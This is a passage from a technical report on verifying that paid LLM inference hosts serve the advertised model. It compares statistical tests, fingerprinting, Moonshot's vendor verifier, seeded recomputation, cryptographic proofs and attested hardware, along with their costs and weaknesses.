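The auditor then finds where the endpoint's answer falls among the 100 local ones. If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among them, so over 100 prompts the positions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A substitute that gives answers the local copy would rarely produce would push too many positions towards 1. To measure the unevenness, the auditor sorts the n positions and compares the i-th with (2i − 1)/(2n), its value under an even spread. The sum of the squared gaps, plus a small constant,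 is the Cramér–von Mises statistic. A large value means the unevenness is unlikely to be due to chance.

Zhu and colleagues allowed each method 100 requests, with answers of up to 30 tokens. They measured statistical power at every level of substitution, from no answers swapped to all of them, and averaged the results. Against 4-bit copies of three small models, their test averaged between 0.39 and 0.64, and the MMD test between 0.21 and 0.63. Neither could reliably detect 8-bit copies of Gemma or Mistral, with averages below 0.1. Both tests much more easily detected hidden instructions that switched off a model's safety training. They are therefore more useful to a customer worried about an unsafe model than to one worried about mild quantization.

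Both tests raised false alarms somewhat more often than the 5% target. When the team ran the same model on two types of GPU, the rank test flagged a difference in 6% to 9% of trials and the MMD test in 8% to 14%. In a live test of Mistral at Hugging Face, the MMD test rejected the endpoint every time, while the rank test did so in 19% of trials. The endpoint had caused a false alarm by dropping the space at the start of each answer, which moved every character one place to the left and ruined the MMD test's position-by-position comparison. Once the researchers restored the space, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21%. Both tests found larger differences at two other hosts, Nebius and Novita, where they rejected Llama 3.2 3B more than 94% of the time.

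Querying the endpoint costs very little, but the test also needs 10,000 answers generated locally. That is easy for a model that fits on one GPU. For Kimi K3, the auditor would have to rent something like Hyperstack's 32-GPU cluster at $64 an hour, so even a four-hour session would cost about $256.

### Asking for a random number

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ from model to model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models thirty times for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max replied 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. His fingerprint test uses these biases to check a model's identity, and each question takes roughly one output token.

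The full version has ten tasks, such as naming a colour, an animal or a city, in each of four languages. For each of the 40 combinations, Bruckner recorded how often each answer came up. To compare two endpoints, he computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answer distributions for each combination and averaged the results. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. An endpoint passes if its average divergence from the reference is below a chosen threshold.

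He collected fingerprints for 165 models through OpenRouter for $34.44 in total. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the full test wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of impostors. With eight combinations and about 120 questions, the error rate rose to 10.6%. A middle version with 240 questions had an error rate of 9.5% and cost between a few hundredths of a cent and a few cents.

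These error rates are good for the price but too high to settle a dispute. Suppose 50 of 1,000 endpoints serve the wrong model. At a 7.3% error rate, the full test would flag about 46 of them, along with 69 that serve the right model, so most of the flags would be wrong. Bruckner's headline figure also comes from comparing two halves of one collection. The test did less well when he compared the same model at different hosts, which is closer to what a customer would do. The chance that two samples from the same model looked more alike than two from different models fell from 97% to 88%.

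Among 34 pairs of hosts that claimed to serve the same model, ten were further apart than the most similar 5% of different-model pairs. Bruckner says this gap is larger than two distinct models typically show, but that overstates it, because the threshold is near the bottom of the range for distinct models. Even GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure was at a distance of 0.392 from GPT-4 at OpenAI, although Microsoft is an authorised host with little reason to serve a different model. He presents all these cases as statistical deviations that may have innocent causes, such as an updated model or permitted quantization.

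The test also doesn't work on models that always reason before they answer, because their first visible word depends on hidden reasoning. Bruckner excluded these models, which is a serious gap for a buyer of frontier models.

Two related tests check resellers of closed models by comparing them with the official service. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask five multiple-choice questions, using 250 requests in total, for between $0.003 and $0.048. They report high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models when the substitute model answers every request. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of what a model knows and puts the cost of auditing GPT-6 Astra at about $0.67. Both tests are cheap enough that cost does not justify leaving a reseller unchecked, even for the most expensive models.

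### What a dishonest provider can do in reply

A provider that expects tests can try to defeat them. It can recognise test traffic and send it to the real model while other customers get a substitute. It can also answer most requests with the real model and only some with the substitute, so that any sample contains little evidence of the swap. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) showed that a provider could evade detection with either tactic, or by quantizing the model it was selling. They concluded that no software-only method is robust against a determined provider.

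Newer results on detecting mixing, where a host uses a substitute model for only some requests, are more encouraging. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from TokenRhythm Technologies, starts from the fact that honest hosts run the same model slightly differently, with their own temperatures, repetition penalties or default instructions. These differences tend to make all the answers a little more or less surprising, whereas occasional substitution produces a few answers that differ sharply from the rest.

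The auditor sends 200 different prompts and uses a local copy of the claimed model to score how unlikely each answer is, in standard deviations from what would be expected if the copy had generated it. The auditor then finds the temperature at which the scores average zero, which removes most of the shift caused by settings an honest host might use, and counts the answers that still score above 3. To set a limit for that count, the auditor runs the genuine model under 16 to 19 plausible honest settings, finds the count that each would exceed only 5% of the time, and uses the highest.

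On 26 endpoints that the study classed as honest, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a substitute model answered one request in ten, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes of GPU time. Given the same tolerance for honest variation, the MMD and rank tests never detected a substitute that answered 10% of requests. That tolerance is realistic, but the comparison is hard on those two tests because neither was designed for so much tolerance and a rival team adapted them.

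All three weak results involved the same substitute, the previous release of the advertised Qwen model. In one of them, the test detected no cases with a 10% mix and only 7% of cases with a 25% mix, and doubling the sample did not help with the 10% mix. An old release is also one of the likelier substitutes for a host to serve, either to save money or because it has not yet updated.

Even so, a provider that mixes to avoid detection gives up most of the profit, because swapping one answer in ten saves only a tenth of what full substitution would. A provider that can recognise tests is the more serious threat, and *API-TAIL* doesn't address it, since its simulated provider chose at random which requests to swap. Zhu and colleagues used real prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT so that the test would look like ordinary use, but they acknowledge that they haven't tried it against a provider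 that knows the method. Bruckner argues that an auditor can endlessly reword and translate requests for a random colour, but hasn't yet tested whether the fingerprint survives rewording. Hundreds of such requests from one account would also look odd, however they were worded.

Cai and colleagues were therefore too pessimistic about mixing, at least when the substitute isn't closely related to the real model. Their conclusion still holds for a provider that can tell who is testing it. A buyer can make testers harder to identify but can't rule out from outside that the provider can identify them.

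### Moonshot's test for hosts of Kimi

In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), Moonshot AI complained that its K2 model performed inconsistently from one host to another and that customers had no easy way to check. The company had published a test of how well hosts handled tool calls, which it later expanded into the Kimi Vendor Verifier, released with Kimi K2.6. The verifier checks whether the model works properly on a given host rather than comparing whole output distributions. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists six checks.

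| Check | What it is meant to expose | Score on Moonshot's own service |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Wrong handling of settings such as temperature | Hosts must pass before going on |
| OCRBench | Faults in reading images, in a five-minute trial | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro | Faults in preparing varied images for the model | 78.8 |
| AIME2025 | Memory bugs and quantization damage that only long answers reveal | 98.4 |
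| K2VV ToolCall | Tool calls at the wrong time or in the wrong form | Used as the baseline for hosts |
| SWE-Bench | Failures in complete coding tasks | The test is not public |

The first check is whether a host enforces the settings Moonshot requires. When K2 reasons before answering, Moonshot requires a temperature of 1.0 and a fixed value for top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens. According to *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, the documentation for this test in the EvalScope toolkit, a correct host should reject every forbidden setting, accept every default and return no errors.

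A tool call is a structured request from the model to other software. The insurer's model might request a customer's policy from a database, for instance. EvalScope replays 2,000 of Moonshot's conversations on the host and checks whether the model calls a tool in the same cases as it did on Moonshot's service. Precision is the share of the host's calls that Moonshot's service also made, and recall is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. The F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum, measures agreement with Moonshot, so a host could lose points for a sensible call that Moonshot's service did not make. A separate check covers whether each call has the right format.

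Moonshot needed about 15 hours to run everything in sequence on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 GPUs each. A customer testing someone else's endpoint would pay for tokens instead, and could pay much more than for a fingerprint. The AIME check runs 30 maths problems 32 times each and allows up to 98,304 tokens per answer, or about 94 million tokens at most. At the $15 per million tokens that Moonshot was charging for K3, the maximum would cost about $1,400, although most answers should be far shorter.

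Moonshot reports a widespread gap between its own service and other hosts. It says misused settings caused a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users reported, which suggests that many hosts were careless rather than dishonest. Moonshot has promised a public leaderboard, but it competes with the hosts it would rank. In the newsletter that announced the K2 Thinking test, it also promoted its own service as better at tool calls, citing an evaluation by another company, Andon Labs. A host that disputes its score can at least rerun the public checks.

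### Error or deception

An honest host can serve the right weights and still do badly on a test. A developer writing on vLLM's blog downloaded K2 from Moonshot's official page, ran it on vLLM, and put it through Moonshot's tool-call test. Moonshot's own service had made 1,286 valid calls in 4,000 requests, with none malformed, but his copy made only 218. A customer who got that result from a paid host would probably have suspected that the host had substituted a cheaper model.

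vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces the failure to three faults in how the software and the model's files fitted together. The most damaging was a missing marker at the end of each prompt, which should have signalled that it was the model's turn to answer. For security reasons, vLLM ignores settings that a model's files don't explicitly declare, and this was one of them. The second fault turned empty messages into stray computer code inside the prompt. The third made vLLM discard usable calls whose labels were slightly wrong, a problem that Moonshot's service avoided by correcting the labels in earlier messages first.

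After Moonshot updated the files, the same test produced 1,007 valid calls (the post also gives the figure as 971). Precision was 81.96% and recall 85.24%, for an F1 of 83.57%. But 318 calls were still malformed, compared with none at Moonshot, because the model sometimes called tools that weren't available in the current request. Moonshot's service has a filter that prevents this, which vLLM lacked. So an honest host could download everything Moonshot had published and still deliver a worse product than Moonshot's.

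A failed test isn't enough to show fraud. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can reject an endpoint serving the right model because a setting has changed. Claims about quantization have the same problem. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguished endpoints advertising different precisions for the same model, in one case perfectly. But each precision came from a different host, so some other difference between the hosts might explain the result.

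To tell the two apart, a customer can first consider whether the host would save money. Serving a smaller model saves a lot, while omitting a prompt marker saves nothing. This financial motive is weak evidence. A close match between the output and a particular cheaper model is better evidence, and Miao and colleagues' method can help establish such a match if the customer has fingerprints of the likely candidates.

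Testers can also isolate some faults directly. The vLLM developer built the prompts by hand and sent them to a lower-level endpoint that skips the automatic formatting. Most of the failures disappeared, which would not have happened if the model had been the wrong one. Many hosts offer such an endpoint, so customers can often run the same test.

The strongest evidence of deliberate substitution is an endpoint whose answers match the advertised model's on published test questions but not on fresh questions of the same type and difficulty. A badly configured server affects both sets alike. The questions have to be closely matched because some topics reveal differences more readily than others, and the customer also needs to check that the host isn't replaying stored answers to familiar prompts. An endpoint that improves only for the account that complained is also hard to explain as an accident.

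The host's response is also evidence, because an honest host can usually name the fault, fix it and explain why the fix changed the results. Proof of intent would have to come from inside the company, in deployment records or staff messages. But the customer often doesn't need that proof, because it can ask for a repair or a refund whether the host supplied the wrong product accidentally or deliberately. Intent matters more when the customer is deciding whether to trust the host again.

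### A test plan for a buyer

The choice of test depends mainly on what the buyer can use as a reference.

| Available reference | Suitable test | Requests to the endpoint | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official service, short answers only | Bruckner's fingerprint, or Miao and colleagues' version | About 250 | Settings can cause false alarms; Bruckner's excludes models that always reason |
| Official service or a trusted host, full answers | Model Equality Testing | 250 | Misses 8-bit copies and small mixes |
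| Weights on the buyer's own or rented GPUs | Rank-based uniformity test | 100 | Misses 8-bit copies and small mixes |
| Weights on GPUs, with partial substitution suspected | *API-TAIL* | 200 | May miss the previous release of the same model |

The buyer should record the exact model version, date and settings used for the reference answers, and collect new ones whenever the developer updates the model. Before testing any other host, it should split the reference answers in two and compare the halves. If the test finds a difference between them, the test is faulty. Testing a second host that the buyer has good reason to trust also gives an idea of how much honest hosts differ. A buyer that uses a router should first set it to a single host, or the sample may mix answers from several.

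At least half of the prompts should resemble the buyer's real work, with personal details removed. Gao and colleagues found more deviations with coding problems and general instructions than with Wikipedia fragments, so an insurer that tested only the fragments could miss a fault affecting its claims summaries. The buyer should write new prompts for each round, keep them private and send them from its normal account, mixed in with other traffic. If it relies on tool calls or images, it should add Moonshot's checks or similar ones, since comparing short passages of text does not test either feature.

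**Sample size.** Twenty-five prompts with ten answers each is a reasonable start for Model Equality Testing. For the tests that use one answer per prompt, 200 prompts is better than 100 if the buyer suspects mixing. More can help. In one of *API-TAIL*'s harder settings, increasing requests from 200 to 400 raised the detection rate for a 10% mix from 33% to 62%. The buyer should choose the sample size and threshold in advance, because any endpoint will eventually fail if the buyer keeps adding samples until it does.

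A full test before signing, a full test every month and a short test every week should be enough for most buyers. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag an honest host two or three times a year. Lowering the rate to 1% reduces that to about once every two years. Buyers should send the requests at varied times, including the busiest hours, when a provider short of chips has the most reason to use a smaller model. A sudden price cut, a new model version or a change of owner justifies an extra test.

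If a host fails the test, the buyer should repeat it with new prompts. At the 5% level, a host serving the advertised model would fail twice in a row by chance about once in 400 attempts. But repetition won't rule out a formatting fault like the missing space, which would recur every time, so the buyer should also read some of the answers, check that both sides used the same settings, and run the test on another host.

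If the endpoint still fails, the buyer should send the provider some of the failing examples and hold back the rest. The buyer should also ask which version of the model the provider runs, at what precision, and with what software and default instructions, and set a deadline for a reply. Meanwhile, it can move sensitive work to another host. When the provider reports a fix, the buyer should test it with the examples it held back and some new ones. A provider that passes only on the examples it has seen should lose the contract. One that disputes the result can offer stronger proof, for instance by letting an auditor recompute a sample of its answers.

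All this is easier if the contract names the model version and the lowest acceptable precision, requires notice of changes, and permits testing. Without those terms, a host that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit precision without telling customers may be able to say that it never promised 16-bit.

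## Proof that needs the provider's cooperation

Tests from outside tend to miss small changes such as 8-bit rounding, and a provider that recognises the tester can pass them. A willing provider can help with both problems. The easiest step is to share the random numbers used to generate its answers, so that someone else can recompute them. With more effort, it can commit to its model in advance and later prove that an answer came from that model. It can also run the model on hardware that reports which software it has loaded, though this may require buying different machines.

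### Recomputing an answer

Checking an answer by running the same prompt through the same model and comparing the results often fails, even when the model always picks its most likely token. Computers round as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds up to 101.

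A GPU does a vast number of such additions for every token, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the GPU is handling at that moment. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times through a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different answers. Specially written software can remove this variation, but only while the hardware and the rest of the software stay the same, which a customer comparing several hosts can't arrange.

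Most services also deliberately choose tokens at random. Software generates its random numbers from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. If an honest provider and the verifier use the same seed, their tokens will differ only because of rounding. Karvonen and colleagues built their method on this.

In vLLM and most similar software, the model scores every possible token. The software then adds a random amount, scaled by the temperature, to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The verifier runs the prompt and the provider's finished answer through its own copy of the model and adds the same random amounts. At each position, it subtracts the total for the provider's token from the highest total. The difference is zero if the provider sent the token with the highest total.

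For example, suppose the verifier's copy gives "approved" a score of 5.0 and "accepted" a score of 4.8, and the seed adds 0.3 and 0.45. The totals are 5.30 and 5.25, so the verifier would have picked "approved". If the provider sent "accepted", the difference is only 0.05, which rounding could explain. A token with a total of 2.1 would give a difference of 3.2, and an honest provider should produce very few differences that large. The verifier caps extreme values, averages the differences over many tokens and compares the result with averages from setups it knows to be honest.

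This takes much less computing than the rank-based test, which needed 100 local answers to every prompt. The verifier runs the model once over existing text, which is typically three to five times faster than generating it.

### What recomputation detected

When both sides ran the model as specified, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The hardest of the three models tested was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only some of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Using 300 tokens, the method distinguished a 4-bit copy from the original with an AUC of 0.9993, meaning a 99.93% chance that a random sample from the copy looks more suspicious than one from the original.

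The claim in the paper's abstract rests on that figure, which is generous because it covers false-alarm rates that no customer would accept. The paper also reports a stricter score, limited to false-alarm rates of at most 1%, on which 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. That score was 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.0000 at 1,000.

Subtler changes took more text to detect. Models keep a working memory of the conversation, and when the team stored that memory at 8 bits, the stricter score was only 0.72 at 1,000 tokens but again reached 1.0000 at 10,000. The standard version of the test never detected a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 on this model if the verifier accepted several types of GPU as honest. When both sides used the same hardware and software, it detected the change within a few thousand tokens. The check is therefore considerably more sensitive when the provider discloses its setup.

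Recomputation is also harder to fool than a test of how predictable the answers are. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a quantized model until its answers were as predictable on average as the original's, the predictability test missed the change, but recomputation still detected it.

For this, a host only has to let customers set the seed and disclose how its software turns seeds into tokens. vLLM's code is public and accepts a seed with each request, so a host that runs it unmodified has little more to do. Hosts also have their own reason to agree, since recomputation could help them catch bugs. In 2025 a bug at Anthropic kept its software from choosing the most likely tokens, and some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic took weeks to find the bug, and routine recomputation might have exposed it sooner.

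A customer doesn't need the host's help if they set the temperature to zero, because the random amounts then no longer matter. Karvonen and colleagues did this in November 2025 with five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, collecting about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers stayed close to the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's were consistent with the 8-bit precision it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra were further from the reference, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their gap.

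A dishonest host could evade this by using the real model only for requests at temperature zero. The shortcut also fails if the developer forbids that setting, as Moonshot does when K2 reasons before answering.

The main limitation is that the verifier needs the weights, so recomputation suits open-weight models, and closed models when their developer is checking the host. Checking Kimi K3 would still mean renting a cluster, though for less time than the rank-based test would take. The team also hasn't tested the method with speculative decoding, a common time-saving technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check.

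A host that is willing to change its software can also record a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal values as it answers. With these fingerprints, the team could detect the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B from two to four tokens, without a shared seed. But a fingerprint shows only that the right model processed the text, so a host could have a cheaper model write the answer and then run the real model over it. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would save the host nothing, because it would still have to run the real model. Yet by their own estimate, the real model processes finished text several times faster than it writes, so the host could still save money. Checking the tokens against a seed as well would detect this substitution.

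### Committing to a model and proving its answers

The provider of a closed model won't give customers the weights, but it can publish a commitment to those weights. This is usually a hash, a short string computed from the weights that changes if any weight changes. The hash doesn't disclose the weights, and the provider can't later claim to have committed to different ones. With a Merkle tree, the provider hashes the weights in small groups, then hashes those hashes together, and so on until a single hash remains. It can later reveal one weight, and a customer can check it against that final hash without seeing the rest.

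*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second commitment, which the provider sends with every answer. It covers the scores from which the model chose its tokens. The provider temporarily stores a record of these scores, which takes up about a kilobyte per token even for the largest open-weight models. An auditor poses as a customer and asks for proof only after receiving the answer, when the provider can no longer change the record.

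To produce the proof, the provider reruns the request at full precision with the committed weights. It forces the rerun to make the same choices as the original run, since the two would otherwise diverge. It then proves how far the recorded scores were from the recomputed ones. The auditor sees only the distribution of those distances, so the weights stay secret.

For Llama 3 70B at its normal 16 bits, about 0.017% of tokens had a distance above 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The share rose to 1.7% at 8 bits, and to 11% when the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 answered instead. A single request contains few such tokens, so checking one request often misses an 8-bit copy. Across four models and three sets of questions, the check caught between 1.3% and 10.3% of requests served at 8 bits, and at least 42% of those served by a smaller model. Guo and colleagues put the false-alarm rate below one in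 100,000, but they extrapolated that figure from a few thousand requests, too few to observe false alarms that rare.

The commitment also covers the number of tokens, including the hidden reasoning tokens that customers pay for but never see. Inflating the count doesn't change the answer, so no outside test can detect it. Guo and colleagues argue mathematically that their method would expose the fraud, but they didn't test this in an experiment.

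The method's prototype still relies on trusted hardware, although the paper's abstract describes the method as working "without trusted hardware". The proof step runs inside an Intel TDX enclave, a protected area of an ordinary processor. The method does avoid the need for protected GPUs. A purely cryptographic proof could replace the enclave, but it would require much more computation.

Keeping the records lowered the number of requests a server could handle by 1% or less, but each audit took 400 to 900 times as long as answering the request. The paper suggests 3,000 audits a day, which would take at least as long as answering 1.2 million requests, though on ordinary processors instead of GPUs. That is about 0.1% of the time a large company would need to answer a billion requests a day, but more than a small host would need to answer a million.

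### Opening a small part of the calculation

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) avoids the rerun by checking only a small part of the original calculation. A model works in layers, computing each value from values in the layer before and the weights that connect them. The provider commits to all these values and weights. The customer picks a random value from the output, and the provider reveals it along with the values and weights that produced it. The customer repeats that arithmetic, then picks one of the earlier values at random and checks it the same way, continuing back to the prompt. Values from a different model shouldn't fit the committed weights.

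On Llama-2-7B, committing to the values took 5.8 milliseconds and checking the proof took 12 milliseconds. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to produce a full cryptographic proof on the same computer. The quicker proof was larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM.

The method gains its speed by giving up some secrecy and certainty. Each proof reveals some of the weights, so the method suits open-weight models better than closed ones. A single path also samples very little of the calculation. Llama-2-7B has layers at least 4,096 values wide, so if a provider tampered with a single value, one path would have at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding it. The customer would need about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of catching it.

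Anchuri and colleagues focus mainly on providers that run a different model, which changes values throughout the calculation. The chat version of Llama 2 differed measurably from the base version in every block of layers, and several attempts to forge matching values failed. They leave protection against arbitrary tampering with language models as an open problem. Comparing the chat and base versions also doesn't show whether the test would catch a quantized copy, whose errors may be harder to distinguish from ordinary rounding.

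Their paper describes another protocol for a customer that sends the same request to two hosts. If the answers conflict and at least one host is honest, the customer can use the protocol to identify the correct answer in a number of rounds that grows only logarithmically with the model's size.

### Proving the calculation without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof can cover every step of the calculation without revealing the weights. The provider writes the calculation as a very long list of equations, then produces a short proof that it knows secret numbers that satisfy them and match its commitments. The provider would have to break the underlying cryptography to fake the proof.

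The difficulty is the amount of computing these proofs take. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer's computation separately and uses commitments to tie each layer's output to the next layer's input, so that many machines can share the work. Each layer's proof is only about 7 kilobytes. If the customer checks every layer, Wang puts the chance of accepting a false proof at about 3 in 10^37, assuming that standard cryptography holds. A large quantum computer would undermine part of that cryptography.

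Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128, where each took 94 seconds on one processor. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with a width of 768. Wang projects that each of those layers would take 68 seconds on a GPU, or about 14 minutes for all 12 in sequence. Kimi K3 has more than 20,000 times as many parameters as this version of GPT-2.

Most zero-knowledge systems also prove a slightly different model from the one in service, because they replace a GPU's usual arithmetic with something easier to prove. Wang found almost no loss of quality from this. But Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that an honest provider can fail to produce a proof when the two kinds of arithmetic favour different tokens.

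Song, an independent researcher, instead has the provider commit to the weights, number formats, hidden instructions and sampling rule it uses. After the customer has the answer, a background program proves that randomly sampled pieces of the calculation are correct to within normal rounding. Song reports that this took 450 seconds on a GPU for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and that an ordinary processor can check a proof of the same size in about ten milliseconds.

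At the default settings, the system can accept a response in which just under half of the calculation is wrong. The same allowance applies to the choice of tokens. Song argues that real cheating affects more of the calculation, since a provider that sends a request to a cheaper model gets all of it wrong. Lowering the allowance from a half to a tenth would increase the sample from 315 pieces to 2,073 and make proving take about 6.6 times as long.

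The 450-second run used a weaker setting with only 153 pieces, and Song hasn't finished the argument that this faster version protects the provider's secrets. The design also deliberately leaves some elaborate cheats out of scope. Song estimates that one of them could let a provider skip about 70% of the work of processing a prompt, although its effect on the answers is unknown.

### Attested hardware

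A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a processor meant to keep code and data private from everyone outside it, including the machine's owner. Remote attestation lets a distant customer find out what an enclave has loaded. Cai and colleagues favoured running inference in enclaves over relying on software tests.

Suppose the insurer wants to send a claim to a host that runs Kimi K3 on such hardware. When the machine starts, the processor hashes the software it is about to run, producing values called the measurement. To show which model it serves, the host must also include the weights in this measurement, usually by having the measured software hash the weight files as it loads them.

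The insurer sends a challenge, a random number it has never used before. The processor combines the challenge with the measurement and an encryption key created inside the enclave, then signs the result with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The signed statement is called a quote.

The insurer verifies the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and confirms that the quote contains its random number, which stops the host from reusing an old quote. It compares the measurement with the expected value and checks that the manufacturer still vouches for that chip and its firmware. It then encrypts the claim with the key in the quote, so only the enclave it just checked can read it. Without this step, the host could let one attested machine answer challenges while a different one served customers. A protected GPU produces its own quote, which needs the same checks.

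A measurement is useful only if the customer knows the correct value. The customer or an auditor can work that out independently when the software and weights are public, but for a closed model the customer depends on the developer or an auditor to publish it. Even a correct measurement doesn't guarantee good service. The vLLM server that left out a prompt marker and broke K2's tool calls could have passed attestation, because it was running the published software and weights.

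Guo and colleagues put the overhead of protecting an Nvidia H100 GPU at about 20%, citing research published in 2025. If that means a fifth less output, the 32-GPU cluster that Hyperstack used for K3 would cost $80 instead of $64 for the same work. The overhead could be larger for a model spread over several servers, since the traffic between them also needs protection. Nvidia claims that its newer Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, run nearly as fast with protection as without it.

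A host may also use hardware that this attestation doesn't cover. Song points out that attestation built on these Nvidia GPUs doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Song also objects that the customer has to trust the chip manufacturer's keys and firmware instead of the host. That is still an improvement for a customer that knows Nvidia and has never heard of the host. It would help less at Hugging Face after its sale to Nvidia, because Nvidia would both vouch for the chip and own the host.

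Researchers with physical access to the hardware have weakened the guarantees of attestation on several current systems. Intel and AMD have replied that their products are not designed to resist such attacks. That position is reasonable when the threat is a remote intruder or another tenant, but less reassuring when the customer suspects the host, which has physical access to its own machines. A customer with that concern also needs to know who controls the data centre and whether an outsider inspects it.

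### Costs and assumptions compared

None of the five papers tests a complete model close to the size of Kimi K3. The table gives the largest model for which each paper reports the kind of measurement shown.

| Method | Largest model measured | Cost | What the verifier must assume | Who has tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation with a shared seed (Karvonen and colleagues) | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Almost nothing for the host; one pass through the model for the verifier | The verifier's own copy and its honest examples are sound | Authors' own results, untested by others |
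| Committed scores with occasional audits (Guo and colleagues) | Llama 3 70B | Up to 1% of throughput; audits take 400 to 900 times as long as answers | Intel's enclave is sound and the host can't recognise auditors | Authors' own results, untested by others |
| Random paths through the calculation (Anchuri and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B | 5.8 milliseconds to commit; 3.4 MB per proof | Hashing is secure and a cheat runs a clearly different model | Authors' own results, untested by others |
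| Full zero-knowledge proof (Wang) | Single layers up to width 128 | 94 seconds per layer; GPT-2 figures are projections | Standard cryptography holds | Author's own results, untested by others |
| Sampled zero-knowledge proof (Song) | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds per proof | Standard cryptography holds and cheating exceeds the allowance | Author's own results, untested by others |
| Protected GPU with attestation | Not given | About 20% on an H100 | The manufacturer's keys and firmware are sound and nobody tampers with the machine | Overhead from other researchers, cited by Guo and colleagues |

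For an open-weight model, a buyer should ask for seeds first, because providing them takes the host almost no effort and lets anyone with a copy of the model check the host's work. For a closed model, attested hardware is the most practical option now, provided somebody the buyer trusts publishes the expected measurement. Committed scores look promising for large providers, especially for checking bills, but people who didn't design them need to test them.

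### How many checks are enough

Because most of these methods are too expensive to use on every request, an auditor has to check a sample. Suppose the provider substitutes a cheaper model on a share q of requests, and a check catches a substituted request with probability d. A random check then catches the provider with probability qd and misses with probability 1 − qd. If the checks are independent, all n of them miss with probability (1 − qd)^n, so the chance of at least one catch is:

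1 − (1 − qd)^n

If the provider substitutes 5% of requests and every check is perfect, 60 checks have about a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution. If each check catches only 20% of substitutions, the auditor needs about 299 checks for the same chance. Perfect checks on a provider that substitutes 1% of requests would also take 299, because only the product of the substitution rate and the detection rate matters. The number of checks doesn't depend on the size of the provider's business, so large providers can afford audits more easily than small ones.

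Guo and colleagues use the same reasoning. They calculate that if 10% of requests are substituted and a check catches only 1% of those, it takes about 3,000 audits to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

The value of d also depends on what the customer asks for. In the recomputation tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the stricter score for a 4-bit copy was 0.98 with 300 tokens but 0.61 with 30. An auditor could judge a long claims summary on its own, but would have to combine many one-line answers, some of which might be honest.

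**False alarms.** The formula assumes that a check never flags an honest answer. If checks wrongly flag 1% of honest answers, an honest provider has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm in 60 checks, and a 95% chance in 299. At that rate, a single flag is nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose instead that the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, and the auditor runs 600 checks and acts only on three or more flags. If a provider substitutes 5% of requests and each check has a 20% chance of catching a substitution, the auditor has a 96% chance of acting against that provider, and about a 2% chance of acting against an honest one. Guarding against false alarms roughly doubles the number of checks.

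These figures count false alarms as independent accidents, so they don't cover a formatting fault that recurs in every check.

If the provider recognises auditors and serves them honestly, q is zero for their requests, and no number of their checks will reveal cheating on other customers. The best protection is to let ordinary customers demand proof of past answers, chosen at random after the provider has committed to them. The provider would then have to treat every request as a possible audit. Whether a 95% chance of being caught would deter the provider also depends on the size of the penalty.

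### What a valid proof leaves open

A commitment binds the provider to one set of weights, but it doesn't show that these are the weights the developer tested or described in its marketing. A customer of a closed model still needs the developer, or an auditor with access, to confirm that the published hash belongs to the advertised version. A provider that commits to an 8-bit model from the start can prove that every answer came from that model, even if the customer expected a 16-bit one.

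None of the proofs of correct calculation keeps a prompt private from the provider. Wang says this about *NanoZK*, where the provider reads the prompt as it would on any ordinary service. The provider could keep a copy of the prompt or pass it to someone else, and the proof would still be valid. An enclave can prevent this, but only if the measured software doesn't store or forward the prompt, and somebody has to read the code to check that.

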